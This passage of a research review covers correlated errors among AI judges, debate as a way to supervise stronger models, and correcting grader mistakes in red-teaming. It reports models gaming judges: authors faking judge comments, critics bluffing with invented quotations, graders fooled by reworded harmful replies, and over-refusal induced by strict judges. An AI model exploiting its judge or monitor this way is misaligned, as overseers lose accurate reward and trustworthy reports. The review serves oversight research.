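Language models that write training questions face the same problem, and Selvendran and Zhang tried to solve it with their reward for disagreement among three solvers. Each solver answers a question ten times, and its most common answer counts as its vote. The reward is the normalised entropy of the votes:

r = −(1 / log 3) · Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the three votes that went to answer j. Three identical votes earn 0, a two-to-one split earns 0.58 and three different votes earn 1. The challenger receives half of this on top of the usual reward for uncertainty, min(p, 1 − p), which is computed over all thirty answers, less a penalty for repetition.

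Under this formula, disagreement between confident solvers can earn more than shared uncertainty. If two solvers always give one answer to a question and the third always gives another, the challenger earns 0.33 + 0.29, or 0.62. If all three favour the same answer but give it only half the time, the challenger earns at most 0.50. The second question is more likely to pose a difficulty that all three models could learn from, whereas the first may show only that one model is wrong. Like Nakkiran's attack, the formula rewards inputs that separate one model from its peers.

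Two of the three solvers are the same Qwen model at different sampling temperatures (which set how random the answers are), and the third is a Llama model. A two-to-one split can therefore mean that Qwen disagrees with Llama, or only that the two Qwen votes differ. During training, the average disagreement reward rose from 0.61 to 0.72. A two-to-one split earns only 0.58, so on many questions all three votes must have differed, including the two from Qwen.

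The solver trained on the resulting questions gained 1.20 points on MATH-500, 1.32 on AMC problems and 1.48 on Olympiad problems, an average of 1.34, but lost 0.60 on the easier GSM8K. The comparison can't show that disagreement caused the gain, because the new solver came from an extra round of training. Selvendran and Zhang started from their baseline, a solver from the first round of *R-Zero*, then ran another challenger round with the new reward and trained a solver on the new questions. *R-Zero*'s own 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for three rounds under the old reward, so an extra round without the new reward might have produced a similar gain. A control could test this by giving the baseline the same extra round with the disagreement term set to zero. Selvendran and Zhang report neither this control nor the variation between repeated runs, and the gain is small enough that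 the extra round or random variation could matter.

### How many judges a committee is worth

When models are used as graders, researchers can measure how often they err together. A standard formula converts n judges with an average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Ten judges count as ten independent judges if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, but as only one if ρ is 1. When ρ is above 0, adding judges can't raise the number of independent judges they count as above 1/ρ.

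*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the vote.

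Kohli defines the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed at least moderately on two-thirds of the items. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings that most people did not choose. Human annotators' errors were also correlated, but less so, with corresponding figures from 4.0 to 5.8.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. The table gives results on 400 pairs.

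| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six above and the five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

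Choosing judges from different companies did not make them more independent. Frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and open models was only 0.07. Adding the weaker models doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, but a vote among the three strongest models was still the most accurate.

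Wrong reference labels could explain the high correlation among the strongest judges' errors, and Hossain and colleagues don't rule this out. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong, that every judge answers those pairs correctly, and that each judge makes independent mistakes on another 4% of the pairs. Each judge would appear to be 92% accurate, and the wrong labels alone would give their measured errors a correlation of 0.48. Hossain and colleagues did check the effect of wrong labels, but on the weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide it. An expert review of the pairs on which all the strong judges were marked wrong would show whether the judges or the labels were at fault.

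### A blind spot that five judges share

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used short factual questions, where the truth is easier to establish. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. To discourage guessing, they made the judges so strict that each accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers.

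Four judges from four laboratories rejected many of the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases. When the judge accepted the answer, the figure was 17 to 29%. Some overlap is expected because each judge rejected roughly half of the right answers. If the judges were independent, the figure would be about 45 to 64% whether or not the first judge rejected the answer. The rest of the overlap comes from doubts the judges share about correct answers.

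Such a doubt can make a model refuse questions it is able to answer, as happened with the capitals of states that no longer exist. The training set contained twelve questions about these capitals that the Llama model could answer, and a judge built on Qwen rejected eleven of its answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other such capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it still knew most of them. Yue and Vance also copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve questions. The model refused 31% of the capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 97% when all twelve were rejected.

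A majority vote of five judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any single member. It still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the two models trained on its verdicts refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Models trained on random rejections refused equally often overall but refused far fewer of these capitals, so strictness wasn't the whole cause. It was necessary, though, because the same judges caused little or no loss at their default thresholds, where they also accepted many wrong answers.

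Each model also picked up quirks specific to its judge. When one judge rejected a right answer that another accepted, the first judge's model was more likely to refuse such answers on new questions. This held in 43 of 44 pairs of judges. A vote among judges can cancel these individual differences, but not a doubt that most of the judges share.

### Optimising against several judges at once

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had earlier found the same limit in reward models, which learn to score responses from human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, they pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds and turned each version into five reward models. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when picking the best of 16 summaries, two models pretrained from different seeds chose different summaries more than half the time.

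An ensemble of reward models that differed in pretraining gave better results than one whose members differed only in later training. According to a larger reward model, 90% of the summaries selected with the first ensemble beat the starting model's, compared with 87.3% for the second and 85.3% for a single reward model. Models that differ from early in training apparently make more independent errors.

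The ensembles still failed where their members agreed. Assistants trained against an ensemble learned to write about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses that people had preferred were lists. Summaries grew to twice their original length. Models rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the outputs far from the reward models' data, where all the members extrapolate in the same mistaken way, so the errors cause no disagreement.

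*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure when several language models served as graders. Their combined reward was smoother than a single grader's. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

Disagreement is more useful for finding one model's quirks. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) rewards a generator for responses that one reward model scores highly but an ensemble disagrees about, then uses those responses to retrain the reward model. As in Nakkiran's attack, the search favours faults that one model has and others lack, but here those faults are the target. The search misses faults that the whole ensemble shares, because they produce no disagreement.

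### What independence would require

If an input that flips one judge's answer also flips a second judge's, that rules out a quirk unique to the first judge but not one they share. How much evidence the second judge adds depends on how often it shares the first judge's quirks. Suppose that half of the inputs that flip judge A's answer reflect real structure in the data and half exploit A's quirks, and that judge B also flips on 80% of the real ones. If B shares 5% of A's quirks, 94% of the inputs that flip both judges are real. If B shares 40%, the figure is 67%. If B shares 80%, it is 50%, the same as with judge A alone.

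Having judges from different companies or with different random seeds is weak evidence that this share is low. The judges should differ in whatever has produced shared errors in these experiments, including pretraining, training data, training method and any hardening against attacks. Judges of different ability also help, though a weak judge makes so many mistakes of its own that its failure on an input means little. The most reliable check is one that doesn't use a model, such as running a program or making a measurement.

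Relying on a second judge also requires measuring how many quirks it shares with the first. This takes a set of inputs known to exploit A's quirks, so that one can count how many also mislead B. If B handles all of 60 such inputs correctly, one can be about 95% confident that it shares fewer than 5% of quirks of that kind. The inputs should come from the trained generator, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that looked interchangeable on ordinary data diverged on optimised outputs. B must also be kept out of the reward. If it contributes to the reward, training favours the faults that A and B share, and the measured 5% no longer applies.

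## Does debate keep a weaker judge accurate during training?

A second judge whose scores don't count toward the reward can reveal that a generator is exploiting the first judge, but can't stop it. Debate is meant to stop it by adding an opponent to the training loop. However, the opponent's reward comes from the same judge, so it is rewarded as much for a persuasive false objection as for a true one. Researchers can't predict from theory which kind a trained opponent will produce for a particular judge, and few experiments before 2026 trained any debaters.

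### Judges who can't read the story

The earliest tests with people found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) asked 194 crowd workers about short stories, with 90 seconds for each story. The workers did best when they also saw quotations chosen by someone who had read the whole story, and adding an argument for each of two answers didn't help further. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), allowed five minutes and added counter-arguments. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone and 72.2% with the arguments as well, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

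In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a story they could not read. The debaters, most of them from a university debating team, could read it and show the judge short verified quotations. Other judges questioned a single adviser, called a consultant, who argued for the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

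Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor liar, so an opponent had little to add. Judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

Michael and colleagues also read the roughly two dozen debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could rebut a lie. More skilled debaters and more patient judges might avoid both mistakes, although a more skilled liar would also be harder to catch.

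A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that other language models could debate well enough to help. Their debates greatly improved the accuracy of both human and model judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved it further.

| Judge | With debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People with five minutes to read the story | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations only |
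| People without the story, human debaters | 84% | 74% with one consultant |
| People without the story, model debaters | 88% | 60% with no help |
| Models without the story, model debaters | 76% | 48% with no help |

Debate can improve a judge's accuracy much more easily when the story is hidden from the judge. A judge who knows nothing about the story has to guess between two answers, so almost any true quotation helps, even one from a clumsy debater. A gain in this setting shows that debate can bring evidence to the judge, but it doesn't show that debate helps a judge find the flaw in an argument the judge can already read in full. A model that supervises a more capable one will often need the second kind of help, because it can read the whole proof or program and still not see what is wrong.

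Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated the two problems by using nine tasks, only three of which hid a text from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. On the tasks with a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all four were more accurate when they could read the text themselves. Compared with answering unaided on the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate.

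Debate beat consultancy on all kinds of task, but a consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline. A more realistic comparison kept only the cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have given anyway. Judges tended to follow a consultant who had chosen wrongly. In debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. That trade-off is probably good for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

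None of these experiments trained the debaters to win. Ansh Radhakrishnan had tried this at Anthropic in 2023, without a significant gain in judge accuracy according to Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, who then found one. They trained copies of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, again on stories that the judge couldn't read. Their judge was GPT-4 Turbo with extra training on human verdicts, so it was weaker than the debaters only in lacking the text. The reward r for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. Of two speeches for the same side, the debater learned to prefer the first with probability

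P = 1 / (1 + exp( −γ · (r₁ − r₂) ))

where γ sets how much a difference in reward counts. If γ is 10 and the rewards are 0.7 and 0.6, P is 0.73.

When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. It didn't rise when they trained a lone consultant in the same way. But the opponent's rebuttals may explain little of debate's advantage, because most of the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy closed when the judge read two consultants side by side who hadn't seen each other's case. The debaters also had to defend whichever answer they were given, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves a model's own answers.

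### Google DeepMind's training experiment

The fullest test of this question came in August 2026, when Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model on mathematics problems with nothing hidden from the judge. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the author of a solution and its critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen during training and solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The author's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

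In each game, the author reasons privately and then writes a solution. The critic reads the solution but not the private reasoning, and replies within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grows the further it goes over. The judge reads the solution and the reply, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. Averaging the votes gives a less noisy reward than a single vote. If the judge sides with the author half of the time, one vote has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.18.

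Only the author's first response matters after training. Kenton and colleagues describe the critic as a way to produce an accurate reward. They compare it to a lawyer who attacks a case as hard as possible, and say it may even lie as long as the author's solutions improve.

The researchers compared debate with a single-player version, in which the same judge reads the solution without a critique, and with training on the true answers. They kept the true answers out of the first two methods and used them only to measure accuracy and detect reward hacking. For the latter they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

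MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

An invented example shows why they preferred correlation to accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85%, and the correlation between its verdicts and whether the solutions are right is 0.58. The model writing the solutions then learns to make nearly all of them look convincing, so the judge accepts 74 of the right ones and 22 of the wrong ones. Accuracy drops only to 77%, because most solutions are right, but the correlation falls to 0.24.

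In the single-player version, the correlation declined steadily. The author's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With debate, the correlation held up for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the single-player version and training on the true answers.

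The gain of two points is modest. The comparison pools three single-player runs and four debate runs, and it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes the result look more certain than it is. It matters more that accuracy did not decline under debate, because a developer without the true answers could easily continue the single-player run far past its peak, but would lose little by doing the same with debate.

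The transcripts fit this account. By 30% of the way through single-player training, about 90% of the author's solutions contained fake comments from another participant, such as the judge, and by 60% nearly all of them did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic in the game, the author didn't start faking comments, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

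Slower training may explain part of the stability, though it wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak. Debate used a quarter of the single-player learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the author's solutions, so the author was under less pressure to exploit the judge over the same number of steps. A single-player run at the lower rate would show how much this matters.

### Checking progress with cross-play

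The win rate between author and critic is a poor measure of whether either is still learning, because it stays flat if both improve at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, in which a model from one point in training plays an opponent from slightly earlier or later. Suppose the author always wins 60% of games against a critic from the same checkpoint. If a slightly later author wins 65% against the earlier critic, and the earlier author wins 55% against the later critic, both have improved.

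Later versions of the author won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of the critic improved against a fixed author until about 25%. Neither showed consistent progress after those points, and the author's accuracy levelled off at about the same time as its win rate. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling, in which each player keeps returning to old strategies as the other forgets how to beat them.

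Each checkpoint played only opponents from within 5% of the run's length, so these games might miss a slow cycle. The same fallible judge also decides the winners in cross-play, so a critic can improve its results by getting better at either bluffing or mathematics.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving a problem itself. This judge's correlation with the truth held up best when the author rebutted the critique in a third turn, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. The author's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, it nearly matched the level reached with the ordinary judge and one critique. The rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge.

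This is encouraging for debate, since extra rounds helped where the judge most needed help. The question about training speed applies here too, because each added turn leaves less training for the author's first solution. The first solution gets all of the training in the single-player version, about half with a critique, and about a third when a rebuttal is added.

In another test, the researchers instructed the author to give wrong final answers. Training with the reward overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as it had without the instruction, whether or not there was a critic. The judge again stayed accurate for longer with a critic. This is a mild test, because training can undo a prompt more easily than a habit that earlier training built in.

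### What the critics learned to do

The main results depended on the word limit. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every game by exploiting the judge's preference for length, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now expect that the critic will normally resort to hacking unless the rules restrain it. They attribute its advantage to the order of play, since the critic sees the solution before attacking and can adapt to it, while the author has to anticipate every possible objection.

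A word limit removes one known bias, but some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that can't explain an error within the limit can't correct the judge. The limit also doesn't remove other biases. Under a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game, although the author's accuracy stayed stable.

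Two further results make it less likely that critics will correct the judge. With the weakened judge, critics mainly bluffed. They invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. In the three-turn version, the author responded with similar tactics, using capital letters and accusations. The judge's verdicts improved with the rebuttal, but not because the arguments were better.

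The reward also made the critic concede less, even though the standard instructions told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. It conceded often early in training but rarely by the end, and a critic instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way. In front of the ordinary judge, late critics mixed real objections to skipped steps with quibbles about the wording of the problem, though the quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes.

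Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic alone, on solutions from a frozen author, using the true answers to compute its reward. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but made only slow progress when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could therefore recognise many errors that it couldn't get the judge to accept. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. Better critics alone may not help much if the judge doesn't respond to good objections.

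### Three other experiments from 2026

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained an author and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The author's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and this exploitation of the judge got worse as training went on.

The author can improve even while the judge's verdicts become less accurate. Suppose that 90 of 100 solutions are right, and that the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, which makes 86% of its verdicts correct. The critic then learns to persuade the judge to reject many more solutions, so that it accepts only 45% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Only half of its verdicts are now correct. But a right solution still earns 0.40 more than a wrong one on average, so a training method that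 compares several solutions to the same problem still favours the right ones. The author stops learning only when the critic can get right and wrong solutions rejected equally often.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critique improves the judge's verdicts, without training any models. They used programming problems and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule behind a set of coloured grids. The critic was free to agree with the solution's author. In the baseline, a consultant defended its own solution and there was no critic.

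They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones. Each score is

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses)

If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts every solution is 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43 because it never rejects a wrong one. The table shows the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

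| Debater and judge | Change with debate | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

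With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge verifies what the critic says. With five pairs, this is only a plausible hypothesis, and because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the data can't show which one matters. Rebuttals added almost nothing in any pair.

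In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own score. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the critic's opinion, which is informative because the critic has no reason to disagree with a correct solution. Training the critic to win removes that information. The critics at Google DeepMind ended up attacking nearly every solution, so only the content of an objection, not its existence, could help the judge.

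Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), tried to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of training one. Instead of changing any weights, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. Choosing the best of n random draws from N solutions picks the one with rank k, where k = N is the highest score, with probability

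(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the chance of selecting the top solution rises from 2% to 18%. The same formula with the ranking reversed selects the critiques that hurt the author most. This let the researchers raise the pressure on the author and the critic separately.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the solutions less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic stopped this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy. The pattern was similar on an easier set of ARC puzzles, except that selecting by the judge's score helped from the start. On formal proofs, a critic reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the author think for longer worked better than debate.

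Arcadia Alignment considers the result on critics inconclusive. The main tests covered only 28 questions, the estimates became noisier as the selection of critiques grew stricter, and in some settings the author already scored close to the maximum.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of the tasks. Kenton and colleagues chose problems that the author still had to learn to solve and the critic still had to learn to criticise. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the author could already solve most of the problems at the start, and the researchers had to limit its reasoning to leave it something to learn. When most solutions are right, a critic rewarded for objecting will seldom find a real error, so bluffing becomes its best way to earn a reward. Solutions to harder problems contain more real errors for it to find. This explanation fits both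 results, but nobody has tested it by varying only the difficulty.

The method of optimisation probably matters as much. Best-of-n selection picks among outputs the model would already produce for one question, whereas reinforcement learning can build a habit that works on all questions, even if the model almost never showed that habit at first. Kenton and colleagues found a hint that tricks spread this way. The gap between rewards on training and new problems was much smaller with a language-model judge than with an answer checker. They suggest that a judge's faults are similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific. An experiment that optimises outputs separately for each question can't detect this, so it may understate both the damage a trained author does and the value of a critic that learns to respond.

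That could also explain why two results on frozen critics conflict. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic that never adapted was enough. At Google DeepMind, early runs with frozen critics did no better than the single-player version, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the author. An author has time to learn what a fixed critic misses over a long training run, but has much less opportunity when the best of 20 solutions is chosen. The Google DeepMind runs were preliminary, though, and the frozen critics may have differed from the trained ones in other ways.

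The same explanation fits rebuttals less well. They added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' work or for Google DeepMind's ordinary judge. They did help the weakened judge and, on two of three tasks, the judge in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, which had to give its verdict in a single token. Both judges that benefited had to decide without working through the problem, and a judge that can check a critique itself has less use for the author's reply.

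### What would settle the question

All four of the 2026 experiments used tasks with answers that a program or an answer key can check. Debate is meant for tasks that can't be checked this way, such as reviewing a research plan or weighing a value judgement, where a judge has more trouble telling a persuasive argument from a sound one. In mathematics, a judge that distrusts both sides can at least try the calculation itself. When there is no calculation to try, critics may mostly bluff, as they did with the weakened judge.

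A test on such tasks still needs some measure of quality. Kenton and colleagues propose using a stronger judge that takes no part in training. This would be easy to do, but Liu and colleagues found that a generator could learn tricks that also worked on judges outside its training. A more convincing test would have human experts rate outputs from early and late in training, without being told the method or stage. If debate works as its supporters hope, ratings under debate should rise and then hold steady, while those under single-player training should rise and then fall. If ratings under debate also fall while the author and critic continue to split the judge's votes, competition between the two is no longer keeping the judge accurate.

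A cheaper version could use forecasting. Two debaters would argue about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the judge couldn't look up or calculate the answer. Researchers could then score the author's predictions after the events had happened.

Several controls would make such a test more informative. The single-player run should use the same learning rate as debate and train on as many solutions. One run should freeze the critic and another should train it, with the same model in both, to resolve the conflict over frozen critics. Varying the word limit, or replacing it with a different rule, would show whether debaters can stay honest without a separate fix for each known bias. At least one judge should come from a different model family, because Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues used closely related models as debaters and judge, and these may share blind spots. Some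 judges should be people, since debate began as a way for people to supervise machines. Michael and colleagues showed that people can judge skilled human debaters well, but those debaters had not spent thousands of games learning what persuades a particular judge.

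## How to tell a real finding from a quirk of the judge

Most published results on these methods depend on a grader's count of successful attacks, accepted solutions or correct answers. A researcher who knows how often the grader is wrong can correct the count with simple arithmetic. Researchers can also test for specific grading errors, which takes anything from an afternoon of reading to thousands of human labels.

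### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose that a red-teaming grader catches 90% of real failures, wrongly flags 20% of harmless replies, and flags 30% of all the replies it sees. If θ is the true share of failures, the share it flags is

p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)

where q₁ is the share of real failures it catches and q₀ is the share of harmless replies it passes. Solving for θ gives

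θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

which here is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. More than half of the flagged replies are harmless. Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders and add a confidence interval. People have to label some replies to measure q₁ and q₀, and the number they label limits the precision, however many replies the grader scores. With 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled harmless replies, the 14% could be anything from about 5% to 24%. Labelling 22 failures and 178 harmless replies instead would narrow the range to between 7% and 22%, because most replies in this example are harmless and the false-alarm rate therefore matters more. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing an uneven split like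 this after a small pilot. In one of their cases, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the estimated rate there is zero, and the interval is unusually short because it can't extend below zero.

The formula misleads when training changes the grader's error rates. For example, training might shift the attacks towards replies that the grader misjudges more often, so that it wrongly flags 32% of harmless replies instead of 20%. It would then flag 40% of all replies, although only 14% are harmful, the same as before. A researcher who corrects for the old error rates would get 29% and wrongly conclude that the attacks have become twice as successful.

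Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind between two models answering the same exam questions. The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.53 on the first model's answers and 0.18 on the second's. Because the formula divides by this quantity, any mismatch has a larger effect when the grader is weak. In one subject, using the same correction for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. A generator can differ as much before and after training as two separate models do, so each version needs its own labels.

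The correction can't recover missed defects when a grader reports none, because p is then zero and the formula gives zero or less whatever the error rates are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that reported no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. In other cases the corrected result is too imprecise to use. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two sets of instructions could have been anything from −15 to +20 percentage points.

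### How graders perform under attack

Developers usually validate a safety grader on ordinary replies, where it tends to agree well with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on replies that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. People labelled 6,642 replies that one grader had flagged as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. That percentage follows from the paper's counts, but the paper prints the figures for harmful and harmless the other way round. On a smaller set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other graders did little better than guessing.

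The graders might do better on other replies, because the sample left out the plain refusals that any grader recognises and kept the harmless replies that had already fooled a similar model. But those harmless replies are the ones that matter for training, because a generator earns its reward from whatever the grader flags. The sample can't show how many real failures the graders missed, since nobody labelled the replies that the first grader had passed.

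An attack usually counts as successful on a request if the grader flags any reply to it. This favours attacks that make many attempts. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. One of the five attacks could make 10,000 attempts per request, and on one model it had the highest apparent success rate. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed, that attack had the lowest rate.

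One recommendation is to collect several flagged replies to a request before calling the request broken. If 22% of flagged replies are real failures and the grader's mistakes are independent, ten flagged replies have a 92% chance of including at least one real failure. But the grader may make the same mistake on all ten replies to one request, so the true chance could be much lower.

The study also tracked replies as the attacks optimised them, and the harm people saw in them stayed roughly flat. This check is useful for any red-teaming method because it compares later attacks with the same method's early attempts.

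Missed failures were the larger problem in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, rewrote them in different styles, and had a person label the new versions without seeing the graders' verdicts. The labels stayed almost the same, but some graders' verdicts changed. The researchers also altered the replies to mislead the graders without removing the harmful content. The last column gives the worst result from three such alterations.

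| Grader | Harmful replies missed, original wording | Retold as a story | Altered to mislead the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate grader on the original replies, and the only one that an alteration fooled completely. With 50 harmful replies, each reply counts for two percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

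A change of style could also make a model look safer than it is. WildGuard's false alarm rate fell from 12% on the original wording to 6% on the stories. If 20% of a model's replies were harmful, WildGuard would flag 29% of them in the original wording and 22% as stories. Correcting the 22% with the error rates for the original wording would give an estimate of 12% harmful, even though the true share was still 20%.

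### Auditing the judge before training

A list of a judge's errors doesn't show which one a generator will learn to exploit. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a way to predict this before training starts. A generator can learn a trick only if it happens to produce it and the judge then rewards it. They therefore multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure:

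exposure = N · (rate of producing the pattern) · (rate of wrongly accepting it)

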